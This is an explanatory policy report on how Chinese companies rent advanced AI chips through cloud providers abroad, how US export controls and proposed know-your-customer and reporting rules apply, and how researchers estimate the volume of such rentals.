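# Reporting Chinese Customers' Use of AI Chips in the Cloud: Measures, Thresholds and Legal Authority

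## How Chinese companies rent chips they cannot buy

Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to ship the most powerful AI chips to China, and its default is to refuse licenses for the best of them. Chinese companies can still rent such chips from cloud providers, which sell computing time over the internet. Several providers have rented these chips to Chinese customers from data centers outside China. No published figure shows how much computing power Chinese companies get this way. Whether the US government could make providers report it depends partly on what export law covers and partly on what providers already know about their customers.

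### What the controls forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These regulations mostly control items (goods, software and technology), and whether an item needs a license depends on where it goes, who receives it and what the recipient does with it. Powerful AI chips fall mainly under classification 3A090, and a "controlled chip" is one that needs a license for China. Three kinds of event can trigger the license requirement: an export, which takes the chip out of the United States; a reexport, which moves it from one foreign country to another; and an in-country transfer, which changes its user or its use within a foreign country.

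Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to ship some controlled chips to users in China case by case. This policy covers Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, and stay under a limit on memory speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the H200's TPP at about 15,800 and that of Nvidia's newer B200 at about 36,000, so the presumption of refusal still applies to the B200.

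A Chinese company cannot avoid the license requirement by buying through a foreign subsidiary. Since November 17, 2023, the requirement has depended on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. It covers any firm that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries, including China, that are under a US arms embargo. "Chinese customer" similarly usually means a company that is based in China or whose ultimate parent is, wherever its own office is.

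This requirement was in some doubt for a year. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that would have required licenses for chip exports worldwide. It did not confirm until May 31, 2026 that the 2023 requirement had survived. A supply-chain source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through the resulting loophole in the meantime (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). The new guidance did not require data centers to switch these chips off. Any count of rented computing would tend to miss them, because a company that runs its own hardware abroad gets no bill from a cloud provider.

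### Renting instead of buying

The cloud service at issue is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents computing capacity and chooses the software. The customer opens an account, picks a type of chip and a quantity, and connects over the internet. The provider powers, cools and repairs the machines. To train an AI model, the customer uploads data and code, the chips run the computations, and the customer downloads the trained model. Policymakers call it "remote access" when a customer uses a chip over a network without possessing it.

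Small users typically pay by the hour, while large ones reserve thousands of chips far in advance. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, describes contracts of five to seven years between Chinese customers and data centers in Southeast Asia. In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a deal in which INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) in an Indonesian data center. A month later, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

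These deals vary considerably in what they make possible. Tan judges that INF Tech's chips would be enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Tencent's order was more than six times as large as INF Tech's.

### Why BIS treated computing capacity as a service

The legal position dates from January 2009, when BIS (2009) issued an advisory opinion in response to a company that had asked the previous October whether the EAR applied to "grid and cloud computing". BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity ships no commodity, software or technology to the customer, so the service falls outside the EAR. If the customer then takes the results across a border, the provider is not the exporter of those results either, because the customer gets the main benefit of exporting them. BIS also concluded that, because the service is not subject to the EAR,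 the provider does not have to ask about a customer's nationality, which matters a great deal for reporting.

Some duties still apply. A provider that also sends controlled software or non-public technical help to the customer is making an ordinary export. A "US person", which includes American citizens and companies, needs a license for any service that the person knows will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Treasury Department sanctions apply separately.

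BIS extended the argument twice. In January 2011 it addressed "deemed exports", the doctrine that giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology counts as exporting it to that person's home country. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), BIS concluded that a provider needs no deemed-export license for foreign IT staff who can access customers' controlled data, because the provider is not the exporter of that data. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with software that customers use online without downloading. The foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so no software is exported.

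Latham & Watkins caution that the opinions answer particular sets of facts and never amounted to a full body of rules. Those facts have since changed. The company that wrote in 2008 described a system that shifted work among whatever machines were free, so nobody could tell which machine a given user had reached. A provider that sets aside 2,300 Blackwell chips for one client can tell. However, BIS's main argument depended on the provider shipping nothing, rather than on this difficulty, and a provider renting out a Blackwell cluster also ships nothing.

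When BIS tightened the chip controls in October 2023, it still left IaaS providers unrestricted and asked for comments on possible rules, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). BIS went somewhat further in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which warns that selling chips, changing their use or providing services to train AI models for Chinese companies may require a license. The warning applies only when the party knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so it does not cover ordinary commercial training. However, "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability of such use.

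### One renter, three data centers

A hypothetical company headquartered in Chengdu wants 2,000 B200 chips for 90 days to train a commercial language model. It is unlikely to get a license to buy them, so it looks to rent them instead.

When a Chinese company rents chips from an American provider in Virginia, the chips stay in the United States, so there is no export that would require a license. For the same reason, CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, pointed out in 2023 that even a Chinese cloud company could buy controlled chips for its own data center in the United States. US law did restrict the provider, because a company located in the United States is a US person and may not knowingly support weapons or military-intelligence work. But providers had no duty to find out where their customers were or to record which chips those customers could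 use, so a provider would be liable only if BIS discovered afterwards that it had known it was supporting such work. The remote-access rule of November 2026 does not change the Virginia case, because it covers data centers abroad.

If the job runs instead in a US company's data center in Malaysia, the American company or its Malaysian subsidiary holds the chips, which remain subject to the EAR wherever they go. In practice the company could ship them there without a license because the buyer was not Chinese, Malaysia was not yet on the list of destinations that needed one, and BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Tan notes that BIS had the power to restrict rentals abroad by putting conditions on chip export licenses but had not used it. Such conditions do little where the exporter needs no license. The limits on US persons applied to the American parent and any American staff, but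 not to a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary, as CSET explained in a companion piece. Whether those limits covered the rental could therefore depend heavily on how the company had organized its Malaysian business.

The Chengdu company might instead rent from a Malaysian company that has bought US chips for its own data center, in which case the chips' owner is neither American nor Chinese. CSET gave the example of a French provider's data center in Indonesia, and thought Washington had no control over it unless US persons took part in the sale. That now looks a little too strong, because BIS's 2025 statement also treats a change in the chips' use as a possible in-country transfer when the operator knows of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. The statement would not have changed CSET's conclusion for a commercial language model.

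Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, has supplied Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). US authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. That is a separate matter, because physically sending controlled chips to China without a license was already illegal.

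BIS now disputes part of this history. The 2023 requirement applies to chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS asserts in the preamble to the November 2026 rule that those words always covered a data center whose main remote user was such an entity. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the test for a main user as more than 50 percent of the site's total computing. On that reading, chips shipped to either Malaysian data center needed a license if the Chengdu company was going to use more than half of that center's capacity.

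Lawyers outside the government doubt BIS's account. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) states flatly that export controls did not previously bar data centers from providing remote access. Many in Congress seem to have shared that view. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which BIS would already have had since 2023 if its account were right. A Senate sponsor of the companion bill said that BIS lacked the power to require a license. Even on BIS's account, the older requirement did not cover a customer with a minority share of a foreign site's computing.

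### Checking, reporting and licensing

A government can impose three separate duties that arguments about cloud rules often confuse. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks require a provider to establish who a customer is and who owns it, and to keep that information on file. A reporting requirement makes the provider send some of that information to the government while it continues to serve the customer as before. A license requirement means that the provider, or the company selling it chips, must first ask for permission, which may be refused.

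In a check, the Chengdu company is asked for ownership documents. In a report, its provider files a form with BIS, perhaps weeks after the work has started. A license requirement could delay the whole project until BIS decides whether to grant the license.

A provider must identify its Chinese customers before it can report them, though it can check every customer without reporting any. Licensing tends to require both checking and reporting. Under the January 2026 policy, for instance, an applicant who wants to sell H200-class chips to a buyer in China must show that the buyer screens its own remote users. The applicant must also list any remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent companies are.

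The November 2026 rule also contains all three duties, but according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule's monthly reports cover chip shipments to US-owned companies in five countries. The reports would show how many chips arrived in Malaysia and for whom, but not who rented them.

### What a provider already records

Providers already have much of the information a report would need, because billing requires the type and number of chips, the hours and the name of whoever pays. They usually bill by the chip-hour, which is one chip available to a customer for one hour. The Chengdu company's 2,000 chips for 90 days come to 4.32 million chip-hours. Customers who reserve chips generally pay for them even when the chips sit idle, so chip-hours measure access rather than work done.

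Billing records also do not show what the customer ran. Tan reports that providers generally say they do not monitor this, although they have the technical means. The payer they list may be a reseller, or a subsidiary with an address in Singapore.

The US government does not routinely receive a count of Chinese customers' chip use. Officials can seek particular records. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for documents on its sales to Megaspeed, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in other countries for that reason. But these inquiries cover only specific targets. To produce a national total, every provider would have to sort its bills by the customer's ultimate parent company and report the sums.

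Opinion on what to do about this falls into four positions:

- Providers should report each large deal or computing job by a Chinese customer once it crosses a set threshold.
- Providers should report at regular intervals the total computing that all their Chinese customers use, whatever the size of each deal.
- The government should require a license for large-scale access and attach reports to it, roughly the course BIS took for foreign data centers in November 2026.
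- The government should not compel reports at all, on grounds close to those that SIIA (2024), a software-industry trade group, raised with BIS: overlapping cloud rules would add little to security and make it harder for American firms to compete abroad.

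## Reporting individual large transactions

Most cloud customers rent little computing power, while the few that train leading AI models rent a great deal. The case for reporting individual deals is that a rule covering only the largest ones would leave most customers alone and still let officials see who was training the most powerful models. Egan and Heim (2023) turned this argument into a detailed scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024, but it never took effect.

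### The argument for a threshold

Once an exporter has shipped a chip to China, the US government cannot take it back or control how the buyer uses it, and a buyer can combine many small shipments into one large system. A cloud provider keeps the chip, knows how much each customer uses and can cut a customer off at any time, so Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds. They thought that under a ban US companies would lose business while China built its own capacity or found it elsewhere. They wanted the government to watch the largest users first and impose restrictions where it found a risk.

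Egan and Heim's threshold is a number of operations, the arithmetic steps in a computation. A provider can estimate the most operations a customer could have performed by multiplying the chip-hours it billed by the chip's speed, without seeing the customer's code or data. They suggested starting at roughly the number OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, its leading model at the time, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models had used that many.

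A provider would keep a running count for each customer and raise a warning at, say, 50 percent and 80 percent of the threshold. Before the customer reached the threshold, the provider would carry out know-your-customer checks by establishing who owned and managed the company, comparing the answers with government registries and asking in general terms what the computing was for. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

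The provider would report only customers that fit a government-defined "high-risk" profile. Possible criteria included being based in a country of concern, having unclear funding, or appearing on the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organizations that exporters need a license to supply. Egan and Heim also suggested including companies barred from buying advanced chips under US export controls, which would cover practically every Chinese customer above the threshold.

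They expected this to cost little. Training a leading model takes orders of magnitude more computing than ordinary work, so most customers would fall far below the threshold and a few would be far above it. Purchases worth tens of millions of dollars also tend to go through a sales team, so the provider already knows something about the buyer.

A threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure US officials later chose, would probably cover Tencent but not INF Tech. If the chips run at 40 percent of their maximum speed, INF Tech's 2,300 would need about 18 months to reach the threshold, assuming they match the B200, and Tencent's 15,000 would need about 12 weeks. This rough estimate fits Tan's judgment of what INF Tech's chips could do.

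Egan and Heim acknowledged several limits to the scheme. Providers cannot easily tell training from inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Developers also experiment before the final training run, so a project's total computing could be two to four times what that run needs. The reporting threshold would have to fall as training methods became more efficient, and customers might split their orders to stay below it. Some dangerous models, such as those that help design toxic chemicals, need too little computing to reach any practical threshold.

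They also cited banking as a warning. US regulators left reporting rules largely unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

### What Commerce proposed in January 2024

The Commerce proposal combined instructions from two presidents. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers. The White House (2021) presented the order to Congress as a further step in an existing national emergency over cyberattacks. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large models. On January 29, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft rule to carry out both orders, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

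According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the draft's two main duties for providers were to identify foreign customers and to report certain AI training. BIS wanted providers to identify every foreign customer, however small, whereas Egan and Heim wanted checks only above a threshold. The draft covered customers from all foreign countries and did not single out China.

It applied to American companies that offer infrastructure as a service, including American resellers. BIS left out their foreign subsidiaries after several commenters argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. This left a large gap, because much of the Chinese rental business runs through Southeast Asia.

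#### Identifying customers and supervising resellers

The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, would have required each provider to write and follow a customer identification program. Before opening an account, the provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and the places from which the customer would use the service. It would also log the internet address and time of each connection used to run the account.

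If the customer is a company, the provider would also identify its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25 percent of it. The provider would verify all these identities, through documents or otherwise, and keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Once a year it would certify its program to Commerce and include its number of customers, a list of its foreign resellers and a description of the tools it used to detect large training runs.

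A foreign reseller is a foreign company that rents capacity from an American provider and rents it out again. The provider would have to make sure each reseller ran a similar program, and give Commerce the reseller's written program within ten days of a request. If a reseller failed to fix a known problem, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

Providers with a strong program against abuse of their services could apply for an exemption from the identification rules, but the exemption did not cover the reports on AI training.

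#### What triggered a report

A provider would report a "covered transaction", meaning a transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result in" the training of a certain kind of large AI model. BIS defined "transaction" as any transfer of value, "whether proposed or completed", so the duty to report could arise before training began.

The draft gave four examples:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model that meets the technical conditions.
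- An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model.
- An American company is training a smaller model for a foreign customer and realizes partway through that the model will meet the conditions after all.
- An American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines housed in another firm's building, in which case the company doing the training files the report.

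The duty depended on the provider having "knowledge" of the deal. BIS borrowed the EAR's broad definition, under which officials can infer knowledge when someone consciously disregards or avoids the facts. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* describes this as covering willful blindness. A provider that set aside thousands of connected chips for a well-known model developer would struggle to claim it did not know. But the draft did not require providers to inspect what customers were running, and a provider with many mid-sized customers might honestly not know.

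#### The deadline and the contents

The report was due within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of the provider learning about it. The text did not specify which date applied if the two differed. A foreign reseller had the same 15 days to report to its American provider, which then had to file with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. A provider had another 15 days to answer a request from Commerce for more information or to correct a mistake it discovered in its report.

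Each report had to contain:

- the customer's name, its beneficial owners and its ultimate beneficial owner;
- its address, the country under whose laws it was organized and the place from which the training request came;
- the means and source of payment, including account or card numbers;
- its email address, telephone number and internet addresses, with the times of access;
- the estimated number of operations in the training run;
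- the expected start and completion dates;
- information on training practices, including the model of the main AI chips;
- the policies for protecting the trained model, and any incident in the past four years that had led to unauthorized access to model weights or source code or to other major damage.

The list did not include the number of chips, the price or the location of the data center, although BIS could ask for them afterwards. BIS estimated that a report would take about 20 minutes on average, which seems optimistic because the provider would presumably have to ask the customer about some of the security history.

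BIS estimated that the whole rule would cost between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range was wide partly because BIS did not know how many firms resold cloud services, and it estimated that between 25 and 1,837 companies would be affected. Five of the seven tasks it priced concerned customer identification programs. The argument that few customers would be affected therefore applies much better to the training reports than to the proposal as a whole.

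#### Penalties and special measures

A provider that failed to report risked a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Failing to report a $100 million rental could thus have cost $200 million. Willful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

The draft also allowed the Commerce Secretary to take "special measures" against customers. The Secretary could ban or restrict accounts for people in a particular country if a significant number of people there were offering or obtaining American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or for a particular person or company involved in such activity. Before acting, the Secretary would have to consult other departments and consider the harm to US providers and legitimate business. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. BIS was inconsistent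 about when measures would begin. In the preamble it wrote that they would begin 30 days after publication, but in the rule text it gave providers at least 180 days to comply.

These powers depended on evidence of hacking or similar abuse, so a report that an ordinary Chinese AI developer was training a large model would not have been enough to cut off the developer's cloud access.

### A definition without a number

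Providers would have had the most difficulty determining which models counted. The draft referred to large AI models with "potential capabilities" that could be used in "malicious cyber-enabled activity". This term covered any model with "the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model", or with other "technical parameters of concern", whose capabilities "could be used to aid or automate" such activity.

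A dual-use foundation model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and performs well at tasks that pose a serious security risk. A model also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to perform well at them. BIS's examples of malicious activity included finding software vulnerabilities, spreading disinformation and "social engineering" (tricking people into giving up information or access).

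Almost any capable language model can write a convincing fraudulent email. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could capture deals involving all sufficiently large models, though Commerce had yet to say how large. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions later and said they might include a threshold for training computation. Until then, a provider would have had to predict the abilities of a model that did not yet exist, perhaps from a contract that specified only chips and dates. If the threshold were a number of operations, the provider could have used its billing records instead.

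Executive Order 14110 contained provisional conditions that were to apply until Commerce set its own. A model met them if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a single-site cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second. BIS did not include these figures in the draft.

### Reports from developers and cluster owners

BIS did use numerical thresholds in a separate proposal that September, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). That proposal had a different purpose, which was to find out what American AI developers were building, how safe it was and whether the defense industry could rely on it. BIS had already sent these developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 and now wanted regular updates.

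The duty fell on "covered U.S. persons", which includes American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, and individuals located in the United States. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (AGORA, 2024) would require them to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations. They would also have to notify BIS when they acquired, developed or came into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

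Notifications were due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, and had to include plans for the following six months. BIS would then send questions about matters such as security, ownership of the trained model and safety test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report after a notification would still have to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters.

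None of this required a cloud provider to list its tenants. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), a submission from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risks, asked for broader quarterly reports and a registry to track large collections of chips. Such a registry would show officials where the chips were, but not who was renting them.

### 50,000 chips for 60 days

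Suppose a Chinese company rents 50,000 H100s for 60 days to train a language model. It signs the contract on March 1 and starts work on April 1. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the cluster can perform at most about 4.9 × 10^19 per second, or 2.6 × 10^26 over 60 days. The run would pass 10^26 operations only if the chips averaged more than about 39 percent of their maximum speed, which large training runs do not always reach.

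The table shows who would have reported if both proposals had been in force, assuming that Commerce had decided the model counted, the provider knew about the training when it signed, and the cluster contained no other chips.

| Arrangement | January 2024 proposal | September 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A US provider rents out chips in Virginia | The provider reports the customer and the training run to Commerce by March 16 | No report |
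| A Singapore company resells that provider's capacity | The reseller reports to the provider by March 16, and the provider files with Commerce by March 31 | No report |
| A US company's Malaysian subsidiary rents out its own chips | Probably no report | No report |
| A Malaysian company rents out its own chips | No report | No report |
| The Chinese company's US-incorporated subsidiary runs the job in Virginia | The provider reports by March 16 if the job is for the parent | The subsidiary notifies BIS by April 15 if it expects to exceed 10^26 operations |

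The September column is nearly empty because a company organized and located in China is not a covered US person, however large its training run. The provider is a covered US person, but its cluster is too small to report. Even at 8-bit precision, which doubles the H100's speed, 50,000 chips fall just short of 10^20 operations per second. If the chips were part of a connected cluster of more than about 101,000 H100s, the provider would have to notify BIS of the cluster. It might do this long before the Chinese company became a customer, and it would not have to name the company unless BIS asked.

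The January column depends heavily on the condition that Commerce never set. Under the provisional figures in Executive Order 14110, this rental would not have counted because the cluster could not perform 10^20 operations per second. Neither proposal would then have required anyone to report a Chinese company's two-month rental of 50,000 H100s in Virginia.

The provider's location matters just as much. The Tencent deal described earlier was with a Japanese provider, so the January proposal would not have covered it unless the provider was reselling an American company's capacity.

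### After Executive Order 14110

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, before BIS had made either proposal final. The revocation removed the instruction behind the September proposal and the part of the January proposal on AI training. The customer identification rules and special measures had a stronger legal basis because they came from Trump's 2021 order, which the revocation left in place. Whether that order or some other authority could support training reports is a separate legal question.

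AGORA lists the January proposal as proposed but not enacted. Any plan to revive it should appear in the Commerce Department's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026), published on August 14, 2026. The agenda covers rules under development or review over the following 12 months. The January proposal is RIN 0694-AJ35, and the September proposal is RIN 0694-AJ55.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 brings back part of the January approach. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that it also uses the EAR's definition of knowledge. However, BIS's main test is now based on capacity and does not require anyone to predict what a model will be able to do. As Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, suppliers need a license if they know that a data center abroad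 will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the chips were in Malaysia, the 50,000-chip rental would be more than 60 times the threshold.

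## Reporting total use by Chinese customers

The November 2026 rule applies its 12 million TPP limit to one data center or to several "linked" ones, which according to Holland & Knight means sites networked into a single pool of computing. Suppose a hundred Chinese companies each rent 700 H100s from a different, unconnected data center. Each rental comes to about 11 million TPP, so none needs a license. Together the companies rent 70,000 H100s, more than the 50,000 in the example above.

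An aggregate report, which gives the government the total use by all of a provider's Chinese customers, would count those rentals. Officials could also use the total to judge whether a restriction was worth imposing. A restriction takes computing power from Chinese developers and revenue from providers, and nobody can estimate either effect without knowing how much Chinese companies rent.

### Two proposals from the 2023 consultation

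When BIS asked in October 2023 for comments on possible cloud rules, two replies raised the idea of reporting total use. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) suggested it as a supplement to its know-your-customer scheme, to cover customers below the scheme's threshold. The Commerce Department would work with US cloud companies to collect figures every six months on how much computing these customers had contracted for, grouped by the customers' geographic region.

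They thought a sharp rise in small Chinese rentals might mean that developers were splitting large jobs to avoid reports. The 50,000-chip, 60-day rental in the previous section comes to 72 million chip-hours. If the customer divided it equally among ten providers, each would see 7.2 million chip-hours and have no reason to suspect a training run near 10^26 operations, but the national total would still include all 72 million. They thought the rise might instead mean that Chinese companies were sending many small tasks abroad to free their own chips at home for training. No threshold on the size of a training run would catch that, because none of the work done abroad would be a large training run.

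A total cannot show which of these is happening, or whether business is simply growing. Heim and Egan treated the total as an early warning that would prompt officials to look more closely and, if necessary, adjust the export controls.

They expected the figures to cost providers very little, since companies probably track sales by region anyway. They also wanted the government to keep the figures confidential and information to pass only from companies to the government, so that competitors would not learn about each other's sales. But the cost stays low only if providers sort customers by region, which misses Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Sorting by ultimate parent takes more work, though less than it did in 2023, because under the November 2026 rule exporters are already expected to obtain information on who owns a foreign data center's customers.

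The other reply, from CSET (2024), advised BIS against restricting cloud access. But it noted that if BIS required providers to report how much Chinese users were accessing controlled chips, the figures could help policymakers measure China's AI research and its commercial use of AI. CSET did not work out what such a report would contain. Neither recommendation names a unit, such as chip-hours or "total access minutes", and minutes would be of little use unless providers counted them separately for every chip.

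### What officials can see while the renting continues

Both replies argued that the United States would lose information if it cut off Chinese customers, because American firms have no record of the models that Chinese companies train on their own chips in China. Heim and Egan added that the United States gains leverage from access it can withdraw, and warned that it could lose both the leverage and the information under a broad ban.

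This is a reasonable argument for letting the rentals continue, but it works only if the government receives providers' records, which it does not routinely do now. So the argument supports open access with reporting much better than open access alone.

Even with reports, officials would have incomplete information. A total would show the quantity of use but not what the customer built. It would not separate training from inference, so a rise in chip-hours could reflect either of the things CSET hoped to measure. Chinese companies might also move to providers that do not report, just as Tan thinks they already favor data centers abroad to avoid American surveillance.

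The events of summer 2026 suggest how useful a total might have been. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of also using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese AI companies reach Nvidia hardware abroad.

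The review therefore started after the model was finished. A return for the first half of 2026 that listed Thailand separately might have shown unusual growth there around the time Kimi K3 came out, but only if the party in Thailand had to file one.

### Does anyone know the total?

In August 2026, BIS's enforcement staff apparently had no count by country of Chinese customers' remote use of chips. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc reports that the review was drawing up two lists, one of countries with black markets that send chips to China and one of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. Staff who already had such a count would have little need to start with a list of countries. Intelligence agencies may know more.

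Aqib Zakaria asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing served companies headquartered in China, and none would say, according to Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Outside researchers have had to estimate Chinese customers' total use from chip sales and news reports. They usually state it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

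#### From 20 million chips to 9 million

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives the widest range for Chinese rentals, between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has since used the lower figure in its advice to Congress.

To find the upper bound, King started with all advanced AI chips sold since 2022 and removed those that a Chinese company could not be renting. The starting figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from company revenues and disclosures.

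| Step | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|
| Count Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 through the end of 2025 | About 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services | About 16 million |
| Remove capacity that cloud providers set aside for leading US AI labs | About 11 million |
| Sort through Nvidia's remaining customers, which Epoch AI groups as "Other" | About 9 million |

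For the labs' share, King included data centers that opened as late as May 2026, because operators need three to six months to test chips after delivery.

The 9 million is the total amount available to rent, so Chinese companies could be using all of it only if no one else were renting any. King calls the figure "outsized" compared with what journalists have reported and thinks the true number is probably around 670,000, if the reports are accurate.

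The lower bound of 670,000 comes from those reports. King describes computing that Chinese companies are renting "or will be renting", and a data center that has not opened yet adds nothing to what they use today. But there are presumably also deals that no journalist has found. The figure is therefore better understood as an estimate of known business than as a minimum.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a nearly identical number, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, but for chips smuggled into China through 2025. Those chips are physically in China, and no cloud provider bills anyone for them.

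#### ChinaTalk's count of about 1 million

Zakaria built ChinaTalk's figure up from individual projects, giving each known project a range of possible sizes. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster that Oracle, an American cloud company, runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. The estimate also covered Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia, as well as data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, for which Zakaria relied on tender documents and other reports. INF Tech's range was narrow because its chip count was known. Zakaria applied a final multiplier to allow for undiscovered rentals.

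A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly picked a random value from each range and calculated the total. The median total was about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, in a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

The simulation's estimate of uncertainty depends on the ranges being right, which the simulation cannot test. The multiplier in particular is a guess about things that, by definition, nobody has observed. A single discovery can also change such estimates considerably. In a similar simulation in the same article, Zakaria's median for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged plot by executives at Supermicro, a server maker, to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

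ChinaTalk's and King's figures seem to agree, but both depend heavily on press reports about Chinese companies' data center deals, so they would tend to miss the same things. ChinaTalk's range also extends below King's lower bound.

Nick Corvino's companion article for ChinaTalk instead estimated China's total computing power from how much work Chinese AI services and developers need done. Its estimate was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the same as Zakaria's total for chips in China and rented chips combined. The agreement does little to confirm the rental figure, because Corvino did not estimate rentals separately and his result depends on an assumption that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment. Assuming 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and assuming 30 percent would give 1.9 million.

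#### What the range means for policy

ChinaTalk also counted the computing power physically in China: about 460,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies bought legally from abroad, 452,000 that were smuggled in and 904,000 that were made in China. If those figures are right, rentals make up between a quarter of China's supply, at the low end of ChinaTalk's range, and half, at the high end. Ending them could therefore do anything from causing a moderate setback to halving China's computing power.

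Claims about how much rentals add to China's own chips vary for the same reason. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says that 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent, which implies that about 1.1 million are already in China. Using ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million, the same rentals would add 37 percent.

Chinese companies can probably use rented chips for large-scale training, though ChinaTalk doubts this because of delays in sending data over long distances. Almost all communication during training is between chips inside the data center, and Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained language models in Southeast Asia.

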